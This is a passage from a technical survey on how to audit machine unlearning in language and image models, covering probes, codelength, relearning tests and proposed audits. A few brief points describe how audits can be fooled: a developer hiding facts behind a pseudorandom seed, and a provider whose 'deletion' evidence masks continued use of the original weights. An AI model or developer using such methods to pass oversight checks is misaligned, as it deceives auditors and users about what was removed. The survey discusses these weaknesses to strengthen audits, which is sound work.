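where L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on *i* examples. With ε at 0.1 bits, the raw string has an SDL of about 90 bits, and the single bit has an infinite SDL because its loss never falls that low. With ε at 0.5 bits, the single bit has an SDL of zero and the raw string about 50 bits. The ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the evaluator's choice of ε.

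The same reversal happened with real data. When Whitney and colleagues probed ELMo for parts of speech with 461 words, layer 0 had the shortest codelength. With 474,838 words, layer 1's codelength was 43 percent shorter than layer 0's. For the smaller sample, the surplus description length (SDL) calculation gave only lower bounds, a sign that there was too little data to rank the layers. Audits of unlearning have the same problem because forget sets are often small.

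SDL still depends on the type of probe. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* describes a codelength score that combines several probe types and can switch between them, much as Blier and Ollivier let the sender choose a predictor for each block.

### Codelength as a check on scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, used codelength probing to check whether they had removed demographic information from a model's representations. They trained classifiers based on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to do tasks such as judging sentiment without encoding gender, race or age. A "scrubber" network transforms BERT's output, and a discriminator tries to predict the protected attribute from the result. The scrubber learns to make the discriminator fail while keeping the main task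 accurate.

A failing discriminator isn't enough, because earlier researchers had found that a separately trained classifier could still recover the attribute. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained new probes and measured their F1 scores and prequential codelengths. These are the results for predicting the race of a tweet's author, where guessing gives an F1 score of 50:

| Representation | F1 score | Codelength |
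|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 74.3 | 242.6 |
| BERT fine-tuned for sentiment only | 81.7 | 176.2 |
| BERT output, trained with the scrubber | 69.7 | 273.0 |
| Scrubber output | 58.2 | 290.6 |

Fine-tuning for sentiment alone made race easier to extract from the model's representations. Scrubbing made it harder to extract, though not impossible, and much of the information remained in BERT's output, immediately before the scrubber.

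The codelengths are less informative than they look. The training set has about 166,000 tweets split evenly between two classes, so a uniform code takes about 166 kbits. If the published figures are in kbits, as in Voita and Titov's tables, they all exceed this. The probes probably overfitted and made confident mistakes, so part of the increase after scrubbing may reflect more overfitting rather than less information. Letting the sender fall back on the uniform code would have avoided this.

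Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also found that one of their training penalties was unsuitable for attributes with two values. It led the scrubber to make the discriminator predict the opposite value, so a new probe could still recover the attribute.

### Dividing knowledge into removed and residual parts

In 2026, several groups probed language models after unlearning. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared each model before and after. Their main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. The label Y says whether a text belongs to the forget set. With B for the original model's activations and U for the unlearned model's, they write

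$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The unique part, called unlearned knowledge, is information about Y that is available only from the original model. The shared part, called residual knowledge, is available from both models.

To estimate the shared part, they train one linear probe on each model's final hidden layer, with a penalty whenever the two probes' predictions differ. The estimate is the entropy of Y minus the probes' average loss. Unlike a codelength, it doesn't account for how hard the probes are to learn.

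The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with an added column for the sum of the two parts. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and gradient difference also trains on data to be retained. NPO and SimNPO train the model to avoid the answers it should forget, and RMU pushes activations on forget-set text away from their original values. Forget quality measures how closely the outputs match those of a retrained reference model.

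| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned, bits | Residual, bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | n/a | 0.002 | n/a |

SimNPO and RMU have nearly the same forget quality, but RMU leaves less residual knowledge. However, the sum should be the same in every row, because it is the information in the original model's activations. It varies by 0.26 bits, so the estimation errors are almost as large as the differences between methods.

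The residual estimate is a lower bound. Goel and colleagues argue that this suits an audit, since a high value is enough to fail a model. A low value doesn't justify passing a model, and the subtraction may treat information as removed when the probes only missed it.

The near-zero result for the retrained reference is an important control, but it is surprising. In the paper's examples, the texts outside the forget set are questions about authors the model is meant to remember, so the label depends on which author a question names, and a retrained model should represent that name too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe on image classifiers recognized a forgotten class with 98.2 percent accuracy in the original network and 45.1 percent in a network retrained without that class. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10 percent, so an auditor should compare an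 unlearned model with a retrained one rather than with guessing.

Some outside evidence supports the residual estimates. They correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that recover forgotten material by fine-tuning, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership-inference test.

### Suppressed answers in hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that unlearning can silence an answer without erasing it. A model's last step, the decoder, turns the final hidden state R into a score for each possible token. Suppose that moving R along some direction changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, to within ε per unit of movement. The output probabilities then hardly change, because they depend only on differences between scores. For sensitive content S, context C and output token Z, the theorem gives two bounds in nats:

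$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here μ<sub>S</sub> is the average position along that direction for content S, N measures its spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. If μ<sub>S</sub> is Gaussian with variance 1, τ² is 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 3.3 bits about the content and the output carries at most 0.00014 bits.

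The theorem doesn't establish this for ordinary language models. In these models the context fixes the hidden state exactly, so once the context is known, the sampled token gives no further information about the true answer. I(S;Z | C) is therefore zero even for the original model that answers every question correctly. The theorem also assumes noise that is independent of the context, which a deterministic network lacks. Still, a new decoder might use a direction that the existing decoder ignores. Experiments are needed to determine whether unlearned models keep answers this way.

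Reisizadeh and colleagues used 80 percent of the forget-set questions to train a new decoder on each layer of several unlearned models, then tested the decoders on the rest. For one question about a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder on one of its later layers produced the correct answer, 2005. On questions about dangerous biology, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO reduced leakage in the output almost to zero, but the new decoders still recovered substantial content. RMU had done well under linear probes in earlier work but leaked heavily under these decoders.

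These decoders are large, with about 131 million weights for LLaMA2-7B, and may learn related facts from their own training questions. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues report neither codelengths nor results for the same decoders on a retrained reference model, so it is unclear how much of the recovered content came from the unlearned model.

The paper also describes training models to resist such decoders. Its introduction reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but its results table gives a leakage score of 13.0, compared with 26.7 before unlearning and 15.6 for the best rival method.

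### Probes with matched controls

A probe that separates forget-set texts from other texts may only be detecting differences in their words. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, designed an audit to reduce this problem. For each passage that a model could recite, such as the opening of a software license, they wrote a similar passage that it had not memorized. They trained a linear probe on all but one of these pairs and tested it on the remaining pair. They repeated the procedure with two sets of passages that the model had not memorized, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on these from its accuracy on the original pairs.

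Averaged over layers, the difference was 35 percentage points for Pythia-70M, 19 for GPT-2 Medium and 30 for Mistral-7B. A Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorized anything, still had a difference of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model on the same seven passages. The two models differed more in the last layer, where the trained model had a difference of 24 points and the random one had −4. Even there, the probe may have detected how predictable a passage was rather than whether the model had memorized it. The control for "Permission is hereby granted" begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", which is a much stranger sentence.

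Rupa and Andy then applied four published unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. With seven pairs, probe accuracy on the last layer was 0.929 (13 of 14 correct) before unlearning, fell to 0.857 (12 of 14) after RMU, and did not change after the other three methods. When they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, the 95th percentile of accuracy was also 0.929, so the test has little power. Gradient ascent almost destroyed the model's ability to predict text but left probe accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the probe was detecting something other than usable memory.

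Rupa and Andy got a stronger result with a small transformer that had memorized invented secrets. They trained it to imitate a model that had never seen the secrets, and its probability of reciting one fell to about 0.00003. But its activations didn't match the imitated model's. The probe's accuracy was still 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 for the imitated model.

Rupa and Andy's unlearning method trains a model to remove the difference that the probe detects. On Pythia-70M it reversed the difference instead, and a new probe on the last layer misclassified every test passage. An auditor could mistake this zero accuracy for complete erasure, although flipping the probe's answers gives 100 percent. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. With seven passages, this raises even a useless probe's average score to 0.656, so the auditor also needs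 a comparison with shuffled labels.

### What a probe's success or failure implies

A successful probe shows that information is decodable, but the model may not use it. Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe had found from one layer of Pythia-70M. The accuracy difference at that layer fell from 64 to 16 points, but the model still recited the passages, and the probability of each token fell by at most 11 percent. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses a causal test that copies hidden states from one run into another. If the original model's later layers can turn an unlearned model's hidden state into the forgotten answer, that state holds the answer in a form a language model can use.

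The strength of the evidence also depends on where the information a probe uses could have come from. Even an untrained network's activations reflect the words of the prompt, so a probe can predict a property of the prompt when the model has learned nothing. The answer to a question about an invented author isn't in the prompt, so if a probe predicts it, the information must come from the model or from the probe's own training labels. Comparing the model with a retrained reference can help distinguish these two sources.

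A representation may still contain information that a probe fails to find. Whitney and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plan even if the code is impractical to break. RMU worked against linear probes but not against trained decoders. Rupa and Andy's method acted on each passage's last token, and a probe that averaged over all tokens still reached an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.96 in the middle layers.

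Tests of a model's answers have the same weakness. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained reference on the wordings used in unlearning. On new paraphrases of the facts they were meant to forget, their loss averaged 2.82 nats (about 4 bits) lower than that of a model that had never learned those facts.

A probe's failure on an unlearned model is evidence that unlearning removed the information only if the probe worked on the original model. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that probes distinguished two contrasting versions of each prompt with 93 to 99 percent accuracy after unlearning, almost as well as before. But a probe for whether the original model would show the unwanted behavior on a given prompt was barely better than guessing, so the researchers could not tell whether any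 internal precursor of that behavior had survived.

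## Testing unlearning by how easily the knowledge returns

A probe does not change the model, so it can miss knowledge that a little more training would bring back. In a relearning test, an evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the supposedly removed knowledge returns. It is difficult to distinguish knowledge that was still in the weights from knowledge that the fine-tuning added.

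### Zero information about the answer

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin by defining removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the training data had said so, a model that has really lost the fact should still have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone from the weights if and only if

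$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. The standard therefore covers anything a person could do with the weights, including further training. It applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out most centuries, and unlearning isn't meant to remove that kind of general knowledge.

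Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, because that would take the distribution of weights over many training runs with different answers. But test results give a lower limit. If a question has four equally likely answers, an accuracy of *a* (at least 25 percent) implies that the weights hold on average at least

$$2 - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where *h*(*a*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. An accuracy of 70 percent implies at least 0.64 bits, 50 percent implies 0.21, and 25 percent implies nothing.

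### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger randomly split the unlearned facts into two groups, retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If unlearning taught the model to withhold a whole category of facts, retraining on some of them may undo this and bring back the rest.

The facts have to be independent for this to work. One invented person's birth year gives no clue to another's, so retraining on the first can't teach the second. Earlier tests often retrained a model on the same facts it was then asked about, and counted the training steps it needed to relearn them. This reteaches the answers, so the count means little unless the evaluator knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Independence also allows much more retraining. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing.

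The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The WMDP set excluded near-duplicates and skill-based questions to make the remaining facts more independent. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each tuned to reduce accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was above 88 percent for all three methods.

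The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80 percent and the unlearned one scores 70.4 percent, for a recovery rate of 88 percent. If guessing would score 25 percent, subtracting that from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 83 percent. The correction is small here but larger when recovery is low.

In a fourth experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years and then used three methods to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods, and guessing alone gives at least 25 percent. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. The other two methods may therefore have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the birth years.

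Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, could make unlearning methods look better than they are. The result also depended on whether the names in the dataset were unique. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. When the names were unique, most of the information did not return.

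To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model they knew contained some. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of those years. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other years raised it back to 83 percent. The test recovered this knowledge even though the model had learned to hide some people's birth years while still giving others. The test doesn't extend to skills such as programming, which an evaluator can't easily divide into independent pieces.

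### An upper bound on what remains

Relearning can show that a model holds at least so much information. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had looked for a limit in the other direction. Their method, called scrubbing, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where Fisher information indicates that the retained data need less precision. They then compare the scrubbed network with one retrained without the forget set, to which they add the same kind of noise. The divergence between the two distributions of weights is an upper bound on the information about the forget set that anyone could extract. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the bound is

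$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(w - w')^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (w - w')\big],$$

where *w* stands for the original network's weights and *w*′ for those of a network retrained with the same random seed.

A weight that differs by the width of its noise adds 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits, to the bound. A million weights that each differ by a tenth of that width add 5,000 nats. The measured bounds were correspondingly large. Removing 100 images from small networks gave bounds of about 3,000 nats for celebrity photographs and 21,600 to 33,400 nats for CIFAR-10. Removing a whole CIFAR-10 class gave bounds as high as 458,000 nats.

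Even 21,600 nats is about 31,000 bits, while the labels of 100 images in ten classes take only 332 bits, so the bound can't rule out that the network still holds every label. Scrubbing also raised the error on new CIFAR-10 images from about 14 to about 20 percent. Calculating this bound requires a retrained network, although scrubbing does not.

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed a score meant to avoid retraining. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, describe the score as based on Fisher information and object that its experimental results did not match the theory.

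### What a model can relearn without having known it

A network that has never seen an image can often classify it correctly. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a network without 100 CIFAR-10 images, it got only 19 percent of them wrong. An unlearned network that got all of them wrong would be further from the standard set by the retrained network, and its errors would draw attention to the images it was supposed to forget. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) formalizes this idea with a definition modeled on cryptography, in which unlearning succeeds if an adversary can't tell the unlearned model from a control model. Because training is random, *Erased, but Not Gone* uses a distribution of retrained models as the reference.

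Relearning speed should also be compared with that of a reference model retrained without the forgotten data. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) unlearned the digit 1 from image generators trained on MNIST, and male faces from generators trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then trained each model for 50 more steps on 20 examples of what it had forgotten, and counted how often it generated such images again. They divided the increase by the reference model's increase, so a score of 1 means both relearned equally.

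The scores were 0 to 0.32 on MNIST and 1.33 to 1.53 on CelebA. The CelebA scores suggest that information about male faces remained in the weights. Mandal and Gottwald take the MNIST scores as a sign of successful unlearning, but a score far below 1 also departs from the reference and may mean that the model has become bad at learning. Gradient ascent, which scored 0, can also destroy a model's ability to generate everything else. Each score comes from one run with 128 generated images per measurement.

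A reference can also relearn a surprising amount. In September 2026, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested image classifiers by retraining only the last layer, on artificial data points instead of images. Classifiers that had never seen the forgotten class still learned to recognize some of its images:

| Dataset | Original classifier's accuracy on the class | Retrained reference after relearning |
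|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 46.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 70.2% | 39.4% |

These figures are averages over ten classes. The features a network learns for other classes can also separate the missing class, so relearning alone does not prove that any knowledge of that class survived unlearning.

Dehghani and colleagues therefore score each model on how much of the class it regains without losing accuracy on the others, and subtract the reference's score for the same class. On CIFAR-10, models treated with an unlearning method called SCRUB scored as high as 0.64, but the reference scored as high as 0.69, so SCRUB's high score alone does not indicate failure. Classifiers treated with another method, Bad Teacher, regained the class with 96 percent accuracy on average, and their scores exceeded the reference's by up to 0.77.

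The reported excess is the largest over all classes, so it can be positive by chance. Classifiers merely fine-tuned on the retained images regained slightly less than the reference on average, but their largest excess was 0.18.

### Counting the bits that remain

Relearning tests usually report accuracy or training time, but an evaluator could report codelength instead. In a hypothetical example, a developer has made a model unlearn a large set of independent facts. An evaluator retrains three models in the same way on some of these facts, then uses each model to encode the answers to 200 four-option questions about the remaining facts.

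| Model, after the same retraining | Bits for 200 answers | Bits saved relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 400 | 0 |
| Unlearned | 150 | 250 |
| Original | 60 | 340 |

The original model's knowledge saves 340 bits, and the unlearned model still saves 250, so unlearning has made only 90 bits, or 26 percent, unavailable to this test. This calculation counts bits that the weights already held about other facts, whereas the EDL of Donoway and colleagues counts bits that the training examples supply.

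Codelength captures partial knowledge that has only a small effect on accuracy. Suppose an unlearned model takes a test of 200 four-option questions and can rule out one wrong option on each but can't choose among the other three. Its expected accuracy is 33 percent instead of 25, or about 17 more correct answers, and luck alone often changes the count by six or more. The codelength falls by 0.415 bits per question, or 83 bits in all.

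Random answers are very unlikely to compress by luck, so savings on them are easy to interpret. But an evaluator who tries 64 retraining settings has 64 chances to get lucky, and should subtract log₂ 64 = 6 bits if reporting only the best result.

The share that remains is less certain than the 250 bits. On average, no code can save more bits than the weights hold about the answers, so both savings are best treated as lower limits. The original model might have held all 400 bits, even though the test found only 340. The unlearned model's 250 bits would then be 63 percent of the total instead of 74. The unlearned model might also still hold everything the original did.

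No published study appears to combine relearning with codelength in this way. The closest is the information difference index of Jeon and colleagues, which has the same form:

$$\text{IDI} = \frac{I_{\text{unlearned}} - I_{\text{retrained}}}{I_{\text{original}} - I_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Here *I* is the estimated mutual information between a classifier's internal features and the labels to be forgotten. A score of 0 matches the retrained reference and 1 matches the original model. The index measures how well the features distinguish a forgotten class, so it doesn't test whether retraining on some facts brings back others.

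Jeon and colleagues show why checking a model's outputs is not enough to test unlearning. They changed only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so that the model imitated the original but never chose the class it was supposed to forget. This took 6.2 seconds and gave a better result on a standard membership-inference test than five published unlearning methods, although every earlier layer was identical to the original's.

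### Audits proposed in 2026

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test whether an unlearning method meets a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be the unlearned model and *R* a model produced from the retained data alone. The guarantee is that, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with *M* and *R* exchanged. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 11 percent likelier in one case than in the other. The guarantee would then also limit the mutual information between the unlearned model and the forget set to 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits. Practical guarantees usually have a δ above zero, so this limit doesn't carry over directly.

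The auditor randomly picks about half of the candidate batches, trains a model on them together with the retained data, and applies the unlearning method. The auditor then uses the unlearned model to guess which candidate batches were in the training data. If the guesses are right often enough over repeated runs, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that ε exceeds some value.

On CIFAR-100, this lower bound was 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retained data and 142.5 for a method based on the Hessian. The Hessian method's proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. For one method whose proof does cover neural networks, the bound was about zero even when the claimed ε was 100,000. An ε that large guarantees almost nothing, so the audit's failure to find a violation is little evidence of how much information was left. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, also had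 a bound of only 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text.

The audit took at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning per method, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues used only small networks. The audit also tests the unlearning method, not the model that a developer releases.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, August 2026) describes an audit that looks for specific private values in a single finished model. The researchers fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then unlearned some of them. The auditor knows the unlearning method, has the questions with the values blanked out, and can inspect the model's token probabilities. One unlearned model's ordinary answers contained no postcodes, but the auditor could still recover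 nearly 97 percent of the characters in the forgotten postcodes from its probabilities. The forget set covered only five people's postcodes, so about one character in 30 was wrong. The same audit scored near chance on a model fine-tuned without the forgotten data.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) aims to let providers give users evidence of deletion. The provider measures how much less probability the unlearned model assigns to each answer than the original model did, expressed as the extra bits per token needed to encode the answer. The audit succeeds if this number is clearly higher for the user's data than for retained data.

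When an unlearning method doesn't produce such a gap, Tiwary and colleagues train the model to have a gap of at least 6 nats (8.7 bits) per token. A retrained reference model might have a much smaller gap, since it could guess many of the tokens. Their deployed system also drafts its responses with the original model and discards those that the audit would flag. The evidence therefore shows that the provider changed the system's behavior, but the original weights and the knowledge in them are still in use.

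| Audit | What a result can show | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | At least some information about forget-set membership remains in the activations | Activations of the original and unlearned models |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | ε is above a certain value, with 95% confidence | Repeated training and unlearning runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Particular private values are recoverable | The unlearned model, its unlearning method and the questions |
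| Dehghani and colleagues | A class is easier to relearn than for a model that never saw it | The unlearned weights, and a retrained reference for comparison |
| Tiwary and colleagues | The provider changed how the model treats the requested data | Both models, the requested data and retained data |

### Why a low count is not a certificate

These audits and the bits-remaining calculation can reveal a failure, but they can't prove that the information is gone. If the unlearned model in the example had needed 395 bits, the evaluator would know only that this retraining, on these facts, had recovered almost nothing.

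The result can depend on the text used for retraining. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearned model seemed to have lost the target information completely. Retraining on one set of related texts restored almost all of it within about 24 steps, while another set had a much weaker effect. Training settings also matter. Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge from a model designed to resist harmful fine-tuning by searching more widely over learning rates and training lengths. They also expect their test to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate place in the model, because retraining on some facts might then leave the others hidden.

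No practical test could conclusively show that the knowledge is gone. Suppose a developer masks the 400 bits of answers with the output of a pseudorandom generator, stores the result in the weights and keeps the generator's 256-bit seed elsewhere. There are at most 2^256 possible seeds, so the weights narrow the answers down from 2^400 possibilities to at most 2^256, which means they contain at least 144 bits of information about the answers. But without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish the masked answers from random bits, so an evaluator would measure a codelength of about 400 bits. Ordinary unlearning is unlikely to produce anything like this, but a developer who wanted to pass an audit could.

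### When retraining costs too much

Retraining a large language model for every audit is usually too expensive. Mandal and Gottwald had no reference for their ImageNet experiments because training a new generator would have cost too much. A developer can avoid some of this expense by adding invented facts with random answers to the data before training. A model that never saw those facts can't do better than guess, so the developer knows without retraining that the reference codelength is 2 bits per four-option question. The developer could check whether the questions contain clues to the answers by testing the model on a second set of facts, generated the same way but left out of training.

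The developer should spread the planted facts through pretraining, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove. Even then, success would show only that the method can remove isolated facts, whereas hazardous knowledge comes from many overlapping documents and can partly be deduced from legitimate science.

To approximate how an existing model handles knowledge it never acquired, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses 50 invented facts. The model's predictions were much more spread out on these facts than on facts it had memorized, so the paper treats spread-out predictions as the target for unlearning. This target could be too strict for real facts. A model that never read about a French chemist could still guess the person's nationality from the name, and an unlearned model should be allowed to do the same.

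If the forget set first appeared late in training, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before it appeared and repeat the rest of training without it. Otherwise, the developer can train two much smaller models, one with the forget set and one without, and apply the same unlearning method and relearning test to them. This shows whether the test can distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge at that size, although a larger model may store the knowledge differently.

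Even without a reference for comparison, an evaluator can reject a claim of removal if the model saves many bits on answers that nobody could guess. A small saving is stronger evidence of removal if the same test recovers the knowledge from the original model and from a model in which the evaluator has deliberately hidden it. An evaluator who reports a small saving should also report the results of both checks, the number of retraining settings tried and the kinds of text used.
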